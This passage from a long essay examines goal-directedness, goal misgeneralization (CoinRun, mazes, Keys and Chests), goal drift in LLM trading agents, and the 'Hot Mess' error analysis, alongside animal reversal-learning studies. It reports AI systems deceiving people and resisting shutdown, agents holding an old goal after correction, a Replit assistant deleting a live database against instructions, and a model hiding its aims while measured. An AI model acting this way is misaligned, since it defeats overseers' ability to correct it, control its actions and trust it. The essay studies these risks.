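One of them involved a network that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 equals 2. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how the network first memorized particular sums and later switched to a general method, which in effect placed the numbers on a circle and added them there. A tester who used only sums from the training data could have seen correct answers before and after the switch without knowing that the method had changed.

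Other results are harder to attribute to familiar examples. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early language model, grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. After examples that used only north and east, GPT-3 could answer correctly for south and west. It could also adapt when the researchers rotated the grids, so that memorized meanings of the directions would have led to wrong answers.

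Othello-GPT, a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, can also handle positions that no legal game could reach. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they edited that representation, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was using it. There is also evidence that some of the model's success comes from a patchwork of simpler rules.

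Othello-GPT is probably the best example of competence in new conditions without a worrying goal. It has a world model, at least of the board, and can apply it to positions that cannot arise in a legal game. Yet predicting legal moves doesn't require any preference about who wins. Testers who check properly for novelty can rule out the objection that the test cases were in the training data, but they will still have to answer Christiano's question about whose aim the competence serves.

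### Where the agent begins and ends

An AI agent usually combines a language model with ordinary software, which developers often call a *scaffold*. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and repeats the process. The combined system can therefore pursue the same goal all day, even if the language model has no goal that lasts from one request to the next.

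*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character that Park and colleagues built on a language model. The text describing the character included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character then had many conversations, and a party gradually took shape. Without the goal, little would connect those conversations or explain the party. It therefore makes sense to say that the character wanted to hold a party, even if the underlying model would have planned a different event just as readily.

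Greenblatt compared such agents to a company in which a manager with long-term aims keeps giving new tasks to an employee who thinks only about the current one. A critic replied that companies work because their members do want things, such as pleasing their bosses. The comparison still shows how a flexible part of a system can serve an aim it doesn't hold.

But a person harmed by an agent will not care which part of it held the aim. Another participant in the 2023 discussion observed that someone could find nothing worrying in the language model alone, yet find a dangerous kind of wanting in the agent as a whole. Harder tasks would also encourage developers to leave more of the problem-solving to the system. The result could be dangerous even if nobody had trained a network with goals of its own.

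Greenblatt answered that people wrote the scaffold and the prompt, understood why they worked, and could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. The language model, which they didn't understand, did not supply the long-term aim. He added that this reassurance would fail if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers have relied far more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so the fact that people wrote the goal down is now less reassuring, though this doesn't show that today's models have hidden goals.

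Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the boundary. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that chatbot users are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. If so, two conversations with the same model could involve two quasi-agents with opposite quasi-desires, and a tester who studies one may learn little about the other.

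Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether language models have actual beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, and answer the same question about the other quasi-states.

Some researchers are fairly confident that the richer states are missing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong evidence that these models have the forms of agency people sometimes attribute to them. On the other side, Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism, a view of attitudes such as belief and desire, doesn't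 require consciousness or intelligence and can allow even very simple creatures to have attitudes.

Much of this disagreement is about how much it takes to have a desire. Someone worried about danger can mostly leave that question open, but they need to know which system they are testing. Deleting the prompt should remove an aim that came from the prompt, but an aim that training put into the model may reappear in every agent built on that model.

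### What would embarrass the view

This view would be hard to defend if an AI system kept the same aim across many prompts and resisted people's attempts to redirect it. For example, a system might keep working toward X after its user asked for Y, and find new ways to reach X as people blocked the old ones. Its flexibility would then be important evidence of dangerous agency, because the system would be using it to pursue an aim that the user had tried to replace.

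Persistence alone would not show that a system is trying to bring about a particular outcome. A model that refuses to help build a weapon, whatever the prompt, may just have a fixed limit on what it will do. A grackle that keeps trying a blocked door may just be slow to learn.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August, Perszyk and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People given this kind of task explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly poorly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. Telling the models to adopt different personas made only a limited difference, so the prompt does not fully explain what a model pursues. But repeating a solution that works could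 be a habit, and the experiment did not test whether the models would resist being stopped.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent that had to reach a goal in grid worlds of different sizes, with different numbers of obstacles. The agent coped well when the researchers transformed a grid without making it harder, but things that resembled goals and had nothing to do with the task affected its behavior. This is some evidence that the agent did not hold its aim firmly. It is not very reassuring, though, because it suggests that the user may not be the only influence on what an agent pursues, and an agent that reads web pages and email will come across many things that look like goals.

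The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from misbehavior. Carlsmith notes that AI systems have deceived people and resisted shutdown, mostly in pursuit of goals that people can recognize. Cases where the goal came from the prompt or the task fit Christiano's account quite well, since someone had asked for the result. But Carlsmith also includes goals such as harmlessness, which developers try to instill through training. If a model deceives people to protect a goal like that, the person instructing it does not fully control its aims.

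He also allows that some of these systems may have come to value power or survival for its own sake, which would be much closer to the standing aim that the view's defenders doubt. Carlsmith had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. The claim that a model's aims come only from its user already looks too strong. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that watching a model cope with obstacles doesn't show where its aim came from or whether a new instruction would change it.

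## The view that danger depends on what generalizes

According to two more positions, flexibility itself is not what people should worry about. The first is that a system's competence and its aim generalize separately, and a system is dangerous when it stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong aim. The second is that systems are dangerous when they can't cope with new situations at all. People who hold this second position would mostly like AI systems to be more flexible than they are.

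*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) attributes the distinction behind the first position to Christiano, who drew it in 2018. He called a failure benign if a system merely stops behaving capably in a new situation, and malign if the system capably pursues an objective nobody intended.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the first experimental examples. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few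 of them.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent had received it only for getting coins. But going right had earned the same score as getting the coin in every training level, and the agent had apparently learned to go right. Someone who measured only how well it got through unfamiliar levels would have rated it highly.

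Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more reduced it further. The original levels varied a great deal, but not in where the coin was, so the agent couldn't learn from them what the reward was for. The coin still had some influence on the original agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

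Their two maze experiments separated other pairs of aims:

- A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Scattering the cheese around a small region near the corner during training did not cure this, and the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large.
- Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to choose between color and shape. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem).

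The agent failed in the second maze only if the developers wanted it to seek lines, and it did well if they wanted it to seek yellow things. Nothing in its training distinguished the two goals, and a developer who had not thought about the difference would have had no reason to test for it.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the worry about power or money, because the agent pursued keys as if they were an end, though they were useful only as a means.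 A useless key also affected the language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

A further experiment by Langosco and colleagues complicates the claim that the CoinRun agent "wanted" to go right, because two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right every time it got there (n = 114), away from the place the critic rated highest.

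### Whether the system could have done the right thing

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns little reward while still acting in a goal-directed way, which they check with a formal test that distinguishes agents from devices. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. An agent that could recognize a coin only when there was a wall behind it would also run to the end of the level, but it would fail because of its limited abilities.

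Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if people could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a system from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or a little extra training. This makes the definition more precise, but testing it requires a second experiment. The 2 percent result for CoinRun is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the finished agent could quickly have learned to fetch misplaced coins, because the agents in that experiment saw such coins throughout their training.

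One of Shah and colleagues' examples was an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from one game to the next. During training, a bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, and kept collecting penalties even though it could observe each one. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck or wandering at random would usually score about 0 or 1, while competently following the wrong bot scored far below zero.

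They also found the pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten examples of working out a sum with two unknown variables, and in each one the model's first reply was a question about the variables' values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied with a question about the value of 6. After the user gave the value, it correctly answered 8. The examples did not show whether to ask only when necessary.

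*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case with more at stake. Suppose developers train an AI system to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The system could learn to predict whether code is correct or whether a human engineer would call it correct. Either way, it would score perfectly in training. The two predictions differ on code designed to fool engineers, which is where people would most need the system's help.

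### Training on the situations where the aims differ

Developers could respond to the CoinRun result by training on situations that separate the intended goal from its substitutes, but they may not know what the substitutes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this problem and then tested them in small simulated worlds.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 training maze out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in that maze, so on average it scores at most 0.01 below the best possible mouse. If training stops once a mouse is within 0.02 of the best, this mouse passes. It will then do terribly where the cheese is almost never in the corner. The first theorem generalizes this example. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the training tolerance, at least one policy passes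 training and then pursues the substitute goal perfectly after the shift. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

The alternative is to train for the worst case. Regret means the same here as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, but for a policy π in a single level θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary keeps giving it such mazes until it learns to go to the cheese. Researchers call this objective *minimax expected regret*. The second theorem is that if training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent will score within ε of the best for any mix of those levels, including mixes it never trained on.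 The theorem requires that the agent can see the whole level. The researchers also assume that developers can train the agent in levels that reveal whether it has learned the wrong goal, and that the reward is correct there.

They compared the approaches in three worlds: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the intended one, though 1 percent was enough in the dish world. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

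The methods based on regret mostly did better. In the corner world, all of them generalized correctly when 1 percent of levels were telling. The most advanced combination used an adversary that could edit levels and an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked in every world at every nonzero share of telling levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

Calculating the best possible score is only practical in toy worlds. It is not clear how anyone would do it for an agent that handles a company's email. When the same adversary had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The levels that could expose a problem had few chests, so the agent rarely scored well by luck, which made its best possible score hard to estimate. An adversary also can't help much if the situations that would expose a problem never come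 up and it can't invent them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI improves, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding situations in which an agent goes wrong.

### Language models that are given a goal

Researchers have run related tests on language model agents, but with goals that came from the prompt instead of training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a stock portfolio at a fictional firm. For example, the prompt set the goal of maximizing profits, while news stories and emails from colleagues pressed the agent to care about carbon emissions without directly telling it to change its goal. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without this pressure and 60 percent with it, its *goal drift* was 0.2.

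When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was to maximize profits and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was to minimize emissions. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its only goal reduced drift considerably. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (chunks of text) in the hardest setting.

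Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models all resisted the pressure for 30 rounds of trading, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. A model's resistance was also hard to predict from how well it obeyed its main instructions when a user openly contradicted them. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but drifted in several others.

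Another of their experiments comes close to the case that would count against Christiano's view, in which a system keeps its old aim after someone asks for a new one. Each agent pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers edited its original prompt to say that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of the same Claude model that reasons before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. But the researchers didn't announce the change, and the edited prompt came before a long record of profitable trading. The agents that kept pursuing profit may have missed the change, so this is weak evidence that they would resist a request they had noticed.

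These experiments show that an agent can keep trading competently while its goal changes. They also show that failures of competence can be hard to tell apart from changes in goal. In one experiment, agents that should have returned to maximizing profit put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the models had recovered completely in other settings, but it could also be careless execution by an agent with the right goal. An agent that never drifts is not necessarily safe either, because, as Menon and colleagues point out, it may be harder to correct if its goal turns out to be a bad one.

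### Failure to cope as the hazard

The second position is the older one in AI safety research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that learns to work in an office, where what it learns might be dangerous on a factory floor. Even without a wrong goal, the robot could do harm by continuing to act in conditions it can't handle. They were especially worried about systems that perform badly in unfamiliar conditions while remaining confident, because then nobody knows to step in.

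Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a more recent version of this argument in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They cite an incident in which the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and customer service tasks, and had each agent attempt every task five times. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds on three attempts out of five scores 0.04.

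Consistency was low for all the models, and the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail or changed the format of their data, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The results were mixed on the 2016 worry about misplaced confidence. The models' average confidence had come much closer to their actual success rate, but their confidence was not reliably higher on the tasks they got right, a problem that had not noticeably improved on the web research tasks.

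Rabanser and colleagues warn that a reliable agent, one that is consistent, robust and realistic about its own abilities, could still pursue a goal its user did not intend.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure people should expect from more capable systems. They had models attempt the same tasks many times and split the average error in two:

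error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They treat consistent errors as the mark of a system pursuing the wrong goal, and scattered errors as the mark of a "hot mess" that isn't pursuing any goal consistently.

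They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, which let them compare sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about topics such as self-preservation. For most questions, they collected at least 30 attempts.

On every task, the models' errors were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had more incoherent errors than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

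Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, much as Flint's program closes in on the square root of two. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging many answers to a question reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, without affecting the bias. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average ten attempts after the first has deleted a file.

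Hägele and colleagues took this as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AI coherently pursuing a badly chosen goal that people trained it to pursue.

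### What the measure leaves out

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, soon objected that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" while making hardly any errors, and he saw no reason to find that reassuring. He also thought the paper selectively emphasized its results about model size, since in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

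Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the results about size are complicated but the result about length is very robust. He thought a model whose few errors were scattered would be safer, because an unintended goal would be less likely to persist from one run to the next. He apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised. In the discussion of RobertM's post, another co-author conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name.

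Even the result about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

RobertM's most important objection is probably that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small model that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time has high bias, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. As a commenter pointed out, the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a very skillful player can have high variance. Bias and variance therefore don't reliably distinguish wrong goals from lost competence.

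The experiments may have missed the kind of error the CoinRun agent made. The agent repeatedly ran past the coin, but only after somebody moved it. That error was consistent, so it would count as bias. Exam questions and software tests mostly reward what training rewarded, so they offer few chances to detect a substitute goal. Finding mostly scattered errors on those tasks therefore reveals little about what a system would do if the intended goal and its substitutes called for different actions. RobertM adds that a system hiding its aims could look friendly for as long as people were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would eventually show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. That seems right, but only if the measurements cover the situations in which it acts.

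*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding and argues that scattered failures are the more urgent danger today. It proposes that an agent may lose track of something important it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or know everything relevant and still choose badly. Repeating the important information just before the decision should fix the first kind of failure, and prompting the agent to find out more should fix the second. The paper predicts that few failures would remain after both remedies, but does not test this.

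### Competence and aim together

The two positions are easier to compare if competence and aim vary separately. These examples describe what an agent might do in CoinRun after somebody moves the coin.

| After the shift | Intended aim kept | Intended aim lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence kept** | Gets the coin wherever it is | Gets past every obstacle and runs by the coin |
| **Competence lost** | Heads for the coin and falls into a pit | Gets stuck or moves at random |

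People who worry about goal misgeneralization are concerned with the upper right cell, where an agent remains capable but pursues an unintended aim. The robustness and "hot mess" arguments are about the lower row, where an agent can do damage whether or not it has kept its aim. An ordinary test of flexibility shows only which row a system is in. To find the column, a tester has to create a situation in which the intended aim and a likely substitute call for different actions. This may not work in the lower row, because an agent that is stuck gives little sign of what it was trying to do.

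How much each cell matters depends on what the system can do. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. An accident can still be very serious if the agent is running a power plant, but the two risks call for different work. Making an agent more robust moves it from the lower row to the upper one. This is an improvement if the agent keeps the intended aim, but otherwise an agent that used to get stuck will now follow the wrong bot around the whole course.

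## Whether behavioral flexibility is a single trait

A tester who calls an AI system flexible after one test assumes that other tests of flexibility would give similar results. Animal researchers can check this assumption by giving the same animal several tests and seeing whether the scores agree. If they don't, it makes little sense to ask whether flexibility in general is a sign of goals, because one kind might be, while another might only be a sign of a short memory.

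### How researchers measure flexibility in animals

Reversal learning is the most common test. In one version for grackles, the bird faces a light gray tube and a dark gray tube, with the openings turned away from it. Food is always in the tube of one shade, and the bird can look into only one tube per trial. Once it has chosen correctly in 17 of its last 20 trials, the researchers move the food to the other shade and count how many trials it takes to reach 17 out of 20 again. In *serial* reversal learning, they keep moving the food back and forth.

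In solution switching, a bird's usual way into a food box stops working and it has to try another. The box, called a *multi-access box*, might have a window to open and a string to pull. Researchers can also measure innovation by counting how many ways in the bird discovers.

Other researchers time how long an animal takes to reach food behind an obstacle. Nothing has to change during this test, so an animal can do well without giving up anything it has learned.

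The innovation counts that Lefebvre and colleagues introduced compare species, not individuals. According to Lea and colleagues, Lefebvre's group first found that, among 17 orders of birds, those with more reports of new feeding methods tended to have larger forebrains than their body size would predict. A later analysis found that the variety of innovations mattered more than the number.

These counts depend on what people notice and report. *What's flexible in behavioral flexibility?* (Audet and Lefebvre, 2017) dates the oldest innovation in the literature to 1921, when tits were opening milk bottles. People were likely to notice birds taking their milk, but a forest bird that finds an equally clever way into a seed pod may never appear in a journal. The reports also mix different abilities, because some describe a new technique and others only a new food.

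### The case against the umbrella term

Audet and Lefebvre want behavioral ecologists to stop using the term "behavioral flexibility" and name the particular task instead. Lefebvre himself did much of the work that made innovation counts a standard measure of flexibility.

Audet and Lefebvre argue that persisting with an old choice is a mistake in a reversal test, but persisting with a difficult puzzle box makes an animal more likely to get the food. The same persistent animal could therefore look inflexible on the first test and flexible on the second. They cite an experiment on gray squirrels in which persistence strongly predicted success at a puzzle, while the rate of switching between tactics did not. Other researchers have cited the same experiment as a case where flexibility and problem solving go together, which rather supports the complaint about terminology.

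Audet and Lefebvre also cite evidence that different tests depend on different brain areas. In reversal tests, rats and monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, keep choosing the old option for unusually long. A different part of the prefrontal cortex matters in *set shifting*, where an animal has to switch, for example, from choosing by color to choosing by shape. Tests of self-control, such as going around a transparent barrier to reach food, probably involve yet another area. However, most of this evidence comes from mammals, while most of the problem-solving experiments used birds.

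Rankings can also change from one test to the next. Orangutans are the best of the four great apes at reaching around a barrier, but they did worst on a puzzle that required one innovation after another.

Researchers have also applied the term to wasps' chemical defenses and to how far a foraging snail pulls in its soft parts. Audet and Lefebvre are surely right that nobody should expect these behaviors to share a cause. Their case is weaker against the narrower claim that tests requiring an animal to give up an old choice have something in common.

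### Fast solvers and slow reversers

Griffin, Guez and colleagues (2013), in *Tracking Changing Environments*, tested Indian mynas, an invasive species. The mynas that got food out of an apparatus fastest also learned faster which of two cues predicted food, but they were slower to adjust when the researchers switched which cue predicted it. Using the feeding task to identify flexible birds would therefore have selected those that were slower to adjust to the switch.

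Florida scrub-jays show a related pattern in learning rather than problem solving. *Associative learning is inversely related to reversal learning* reports that jays that were better at learning an association were worse at reversing one. This may be because firmly learned associations are harder to unlearn. Benedict (2023) mentions similar findings that better memory often goes with worse performance on flexibility tests.

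In other birds, the measures seem unrelated. *Coping with Uncertainty* compared woodpecker finches from an unpredictable dry zone with woodpecker finches from a more stable forest. The dry-zone finches reversed faster but were no better at solving problems. Logan (2016), in *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors*, counted four earlier studies that found no correlation between reversal speed and problem solving, and two in which faster learners were slower to reverse.

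One of the four was Logan's own *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird*, in which grackles dropped objects into a tube of water to raise the level and bring floating food within reach. Heavy objects worked better than light ones until Logan made the heavy ones useless. She found no correlation between whether a bird then changed which objects it preferred and how quickly it had reversed a color preference.

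But only five birds took both tests, and an attraction to the magnet in the apparatus had distorted two birds' results. Even with eight birds, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. A sample that small would usually miss a moderately strong relationship, so the null results are much weaker evidence than the negative correlation in mynas.

### How consistent a grackle is

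Before asking whether two tests agree, it helps to know whether one test agrees with itself. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures*, by McCune and colleagues, calculated the *repeatability* of reversal speed:

R = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within))

V(between) is how much the birds differ from one another, and V(within) is how much each bird's results vary. R would be 1 if every bird always took its own fixed number of trials, and 0 if the birds differed only by chance.

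Nine grackles completed 68 reversals. After allowing for the birds' general improvement with practice, only about 13 percent of the remaining variation came from lasting differences between birds (a repeatability of 0.13, with a 95 percent interval from almost 0 to 0.43). This was still higher than in simulations where birds performed randomly. The training may have lowered repeatability, because the birds kept going until they were fast, which would have made them more alike.

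A noisy test also makes real relationships look weak. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of the two tests. Suppose reversal speed and some other test reflect exactly the same trait, so that the true correlation is 1, and the other test is perfectly repeatable. If the repeatability of reversal speed is 0.13, the observed correlation will be only about 0.36. That is another reason not to read much into the null results. Noise does not usually turn a positive relationship into a negative one, however, so it is not a good explanation for the mynas.

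McCune and colleagues then compared 15 grackles' performance on reversal learning and two multi-access boxes, one plastic and one carved from a log. Birds that switched quickly on one task tended to switch quickly on the others (repeatability 0.36, interval 0.10 to 0.64). They conclude that the tasks probably measure the same underlying trait, and their result is the best evidence for a common trait in these birds.

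It is odd that the birds were more consistent across three different tasks than within one of them. McCune and colleagues suggest that performance varies more in the tube task because the food is hidden, so the birds have to remember what they learned about each tube and may fall back on choosing one side. In both boxes, they could see the food. Motivation may instead explain the consistency across tasks. The researchers compared the tasks using times in seconds, so a bird that was slow to approach any apparatus would have looked inflexible on all three. Earlier work with pheasants found that success on several problem-solving tasks depended on motivation and persistence rather than problem-solving ability.

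Agreement between tests is one sign of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Researchers also need to show that the test does not measure something else. McCune and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks might measure *inhibition*, the ability to hold back a response. In related work, the grackles that reversed faster were also better at ignoring a symbol that earned them nothing. Logan had earlier found no links between reversal and fear of new objects, exploration, risk aversion, persistence, or the number of different movements a bird tried, but she again had only eight birds.

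### Whether training on one test helps with another

Training offers a more direct test than correlation. If researchers train randomly chosen birds to be better at reversal and those birds are then also better at something else, differences in temperament or upbringing are unlikely to explain it. Logan, Lukas and colleagues (2023) ran this test on wild-caught grackles in *Behavioral flexibility is manipulable and it improves flexibility and innovativeness*. Each bird in the trained group went through serial reversals until it managed two in a row in 50 trials or fewer. Each control bird had one reversal and then a similar number of trials with two yellow tubes that both contained food, so it got used to tubes without having anything to reverse.

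The trained birds needed a median of 75 trials for their first reversal and 40 for their last. The control birds needed 70 for their only reversal. The design built in some improvement, since a bird could finish the training only by getting faster, but eight of the nine birds finished.

The researchers then gave both groups the plastic and wooden boxes, each with four ways in.

| | Plastic box | Wooden box |
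|---|---|---|
| **Trying another way in after one stopped working** | Trained birds were faster | No clear difference |
| **Number of ways in solved** | No clear difference | Trained birds solved about 1.2 more |

Training therefore helped with different things on the two boxes. Each comparison involved only 11 to 15 birds. Logan and colleagues reran three of their analyses without one bird, and the conclusion of one changed.

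The birds' first reversals, before any training, are also hard to reconcile with a single trait. Birds that were quick at their first reversal were quicker to switch on the plastic box but slower to switch on the wooden one. Scores on the two boxes were positively correlated (0.74 for switching speed), but only six birds had switching times for both, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

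Even changing the equipment can change what a test measures. Logan and colleagues had planned a second reversal test, in which the birds would peck at shapes on a touchscreen. The four grackles that tried it needed hundreds more trials to form a preference than with the tubes, and their progress was so erratic that the researchers dropped the test. The screen was probably not the whole problem, because grackles had managed a self-control task on it. Logan and colleagues concluded that the touchscreen and tube tests did not measure the same thing in these birds, although both were called reversal learning. Testers of AI systems may have the same trouble when they turn an animal test into text.

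Carry-over between the two tests doesn't necessarily show that they depend on one trait. Logan and colleagues think the trained birds were moving toward a rule: stay with a choice while it is rewarded, and switch when the rewards stop. A bird that has learned such a rule can also apply it to a box. None of the grackles followed the rule perfectly. A perfect follower would switch tubes after one unrewarded choice, but they all kept trying both tubes for a while before settling on one.

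Two birds can also get faster in different ways, so even a single score on a single test can have more than one cause. Lukas used models of learning to separate how quickly a grackle changed its opinion of a tube from how strongly that opinion influenced its choices. The trained birds had improved through two different strategies, and some did so by exploring more. A bird whose choices depend less on what it has learned will try the other tube sooner after a switch.

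### How one number can imitate flexibility

The simulated animal of Lea and colleagues shows this more exactly, because its programmers know everything about it. Its learning rule changes the strengths of its ten responses, and *u* affects only the separate rule that turns those strengths into choices. If s is a response's strength and p its probability, this selection rule amounts to

p ∝ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + u)

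Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion back to a position on the curve. The rule finds the position that matches the strength, moves it by *u*, and converts the new position to a proportion. The program then rescales the ten results to add up to one.

Suppose one response has a strength of 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally. An animal with *u* at 0 chooses the leading response 50 percent of the time. An animal with *u* at −1 chooses it about 79 percent of the time, and one with *u* at +1 only about 25 percent. The three animals behave very differently even though they have learned the same things.

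Lea and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of learning and reversal for each value of *u*, with these average results:

| *u* | Responses needed to learn | Strength of the rewarded response by then | Responses needed to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 66 | 0.64 | 86 |
| 0 | 95 | 0.82 | 130 |
| +1 | 167 | 0.98 | 193 |

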